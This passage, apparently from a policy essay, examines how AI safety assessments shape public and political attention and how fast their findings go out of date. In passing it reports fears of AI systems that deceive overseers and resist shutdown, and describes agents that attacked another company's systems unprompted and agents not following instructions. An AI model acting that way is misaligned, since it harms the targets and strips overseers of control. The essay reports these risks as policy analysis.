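Most of the attention went to sudden disaster. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained the researchers' fears: people using AI to make weapons or attack infrastructure, systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI that improves itself faster than anyone can follow. All three could happen quickly, and none requires institutions to stop depending on people. Even the OECD's AI incident monitor responded to the news. Its entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), classifies the resignation as a hazard because nobody had yet been harmed but somebody plausibly could be.

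The public was already worried about slower changes before the summer's events. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% feared job losses and 56% feared that people would come to depend on AI for their thinking. In May 2026, most Americans polled by CBS News (2026) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had worsened after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. These fears are about people's own work and minds, and they do not show that anyone was thinking about political influence. The assessments are unlikely to have caused them, since the Report's publicists left both subjects out of their highlights.

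No published poll appears to have asked the same questions before and after September, so no one can say whether fear of extinction displaced fear of unemployment. There is some evidence of what specialists and politicians focused on. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* published six issues between 15 September and 24 November, with headlines about the resignation, talks between the United States and China, a White House accord, cyberattacks, the midterm elections and accusations of recklessness against Anthropic. None mentions work or wages, although a group founded to prevent catastrophes would probably have chosen similar subjects anyway. The UN Panel wrote its first brief about the break-in, though it could have chosen almost any subject.

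This diversion of attention may still help with slow risks. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. If it worked, the ban would delay both superintelligence and full gradual disempowerment, which requires AI that is better than people at nearly all cognitive work. But it would not stop employers from replacing clerks with the models they already have, and a government that passed it might feel it had dealt with AI.

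### How quickly the findings aged

The 2026 edition of the Report covers research published before December 2025. It concluded that AI systems were not yet capable of causing a loss of control, and Computer Weekly reported this. In July 2026, seven months after the cut-off, hundreds of agents attacked another company's systems without anyone having told them to. The conclusion was not strictly wrong, because the Report uses "loss of control" only for AI operating outside anyone's control, and the attack ended within days. But a minister who had relied on that conclusion would have been poorly prepared for the attack.

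Other findings went out of date in a more ordinary way. The February edition estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week, and by July UN News was reporting over a billion. According to the Report, the length of software tasks that agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. Tanner and colleagues give the UN Panel's figure as every four to seven months. At those rates, agents would be completing tasks two to 3.4 times as long by July 2026 as at the Report's research cutoff, and four to 11 times as long by the edition's first anniversary.

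The UN Panel had more recent material but the same difficulty. Ressa told reporters that its figures ran through May and that this "already feels like a while ago". But within two weeks, OpenAI's agents confirmed the Panel's more general warning that nothing guarantees an agent will follow instructions. Statements about what AI cannot yet do seem to go out of date fastest, and they are also the most likely to reassure readers.

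The International AI Safety Report issued two Key Updates in the year between its full editions, the first after nine months. The UN Panel's first brief came two months after the incident it examined. Corrections at that pace can keep a government from relying on an outdated finding for a whole year. They could not have helped in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models. It lifted the restrictions the night before the Panel's report came out.

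For gradual disempowerment, most of the delay is in the research. Bengio said at the launch that a study of AI's effect on jobs takes one or two years, during which AI keeps improving. The Panel's figure for young American workers was out of date by August, when the payroll study behind it reported a wider gap. Even a panel that published on wages every month would be describing the effects of older models. Bengio suggested paying for more independent research outside the AI companies, particularly by social scientists.

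### Too early to tell, or already fading

Defenders of the assessments can fairly say it is too early to expect much more. The Report's first full edition is not yet two years old, and the UN Panel has published only a preliminary report. American scientists produced ozone assessments for a decade before governments agreed on any limits. Tanner and colleagues describe some participants who saw Geneva as a partial success, because the Panel had got the UN talking about safety and security as well as capacity, and because countries in the global South had their first real opportunity to shape the discussion.

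Others at the same meeting found the Dialogue abstract and could not see where it would lead. Sceptics argue that no one has to act on a report once it is published. Governments ignored the Report in both summit texts, and in Geneva they heard the Panel's findings but left with only four areas of convergence. Ressa conceded part of this at the launch, saying that careful warnings are "quiet by nature" and that "quiet loses to loud". Senators were discussing Coxon's louder post within two days.

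The sceptics are more convincing about summits, and the defenders about legislation. Neither side can yet say much about whether regular reports would bring a problem back to public attention after people had lost interest in it, which is the hope that matters most for a slow harm. This is untested because public interest in AI has grown for most of the time since the first summit and has not yet gone through the long decline that Downs described.

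The UN Panel's members serve until 2029, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Governments will review the Global Digital Compact at the same time. If they let the Dialogue lapse, the Panel could keep reporting for almost two more years without a dedicated meeting where governments had to hear its findings.
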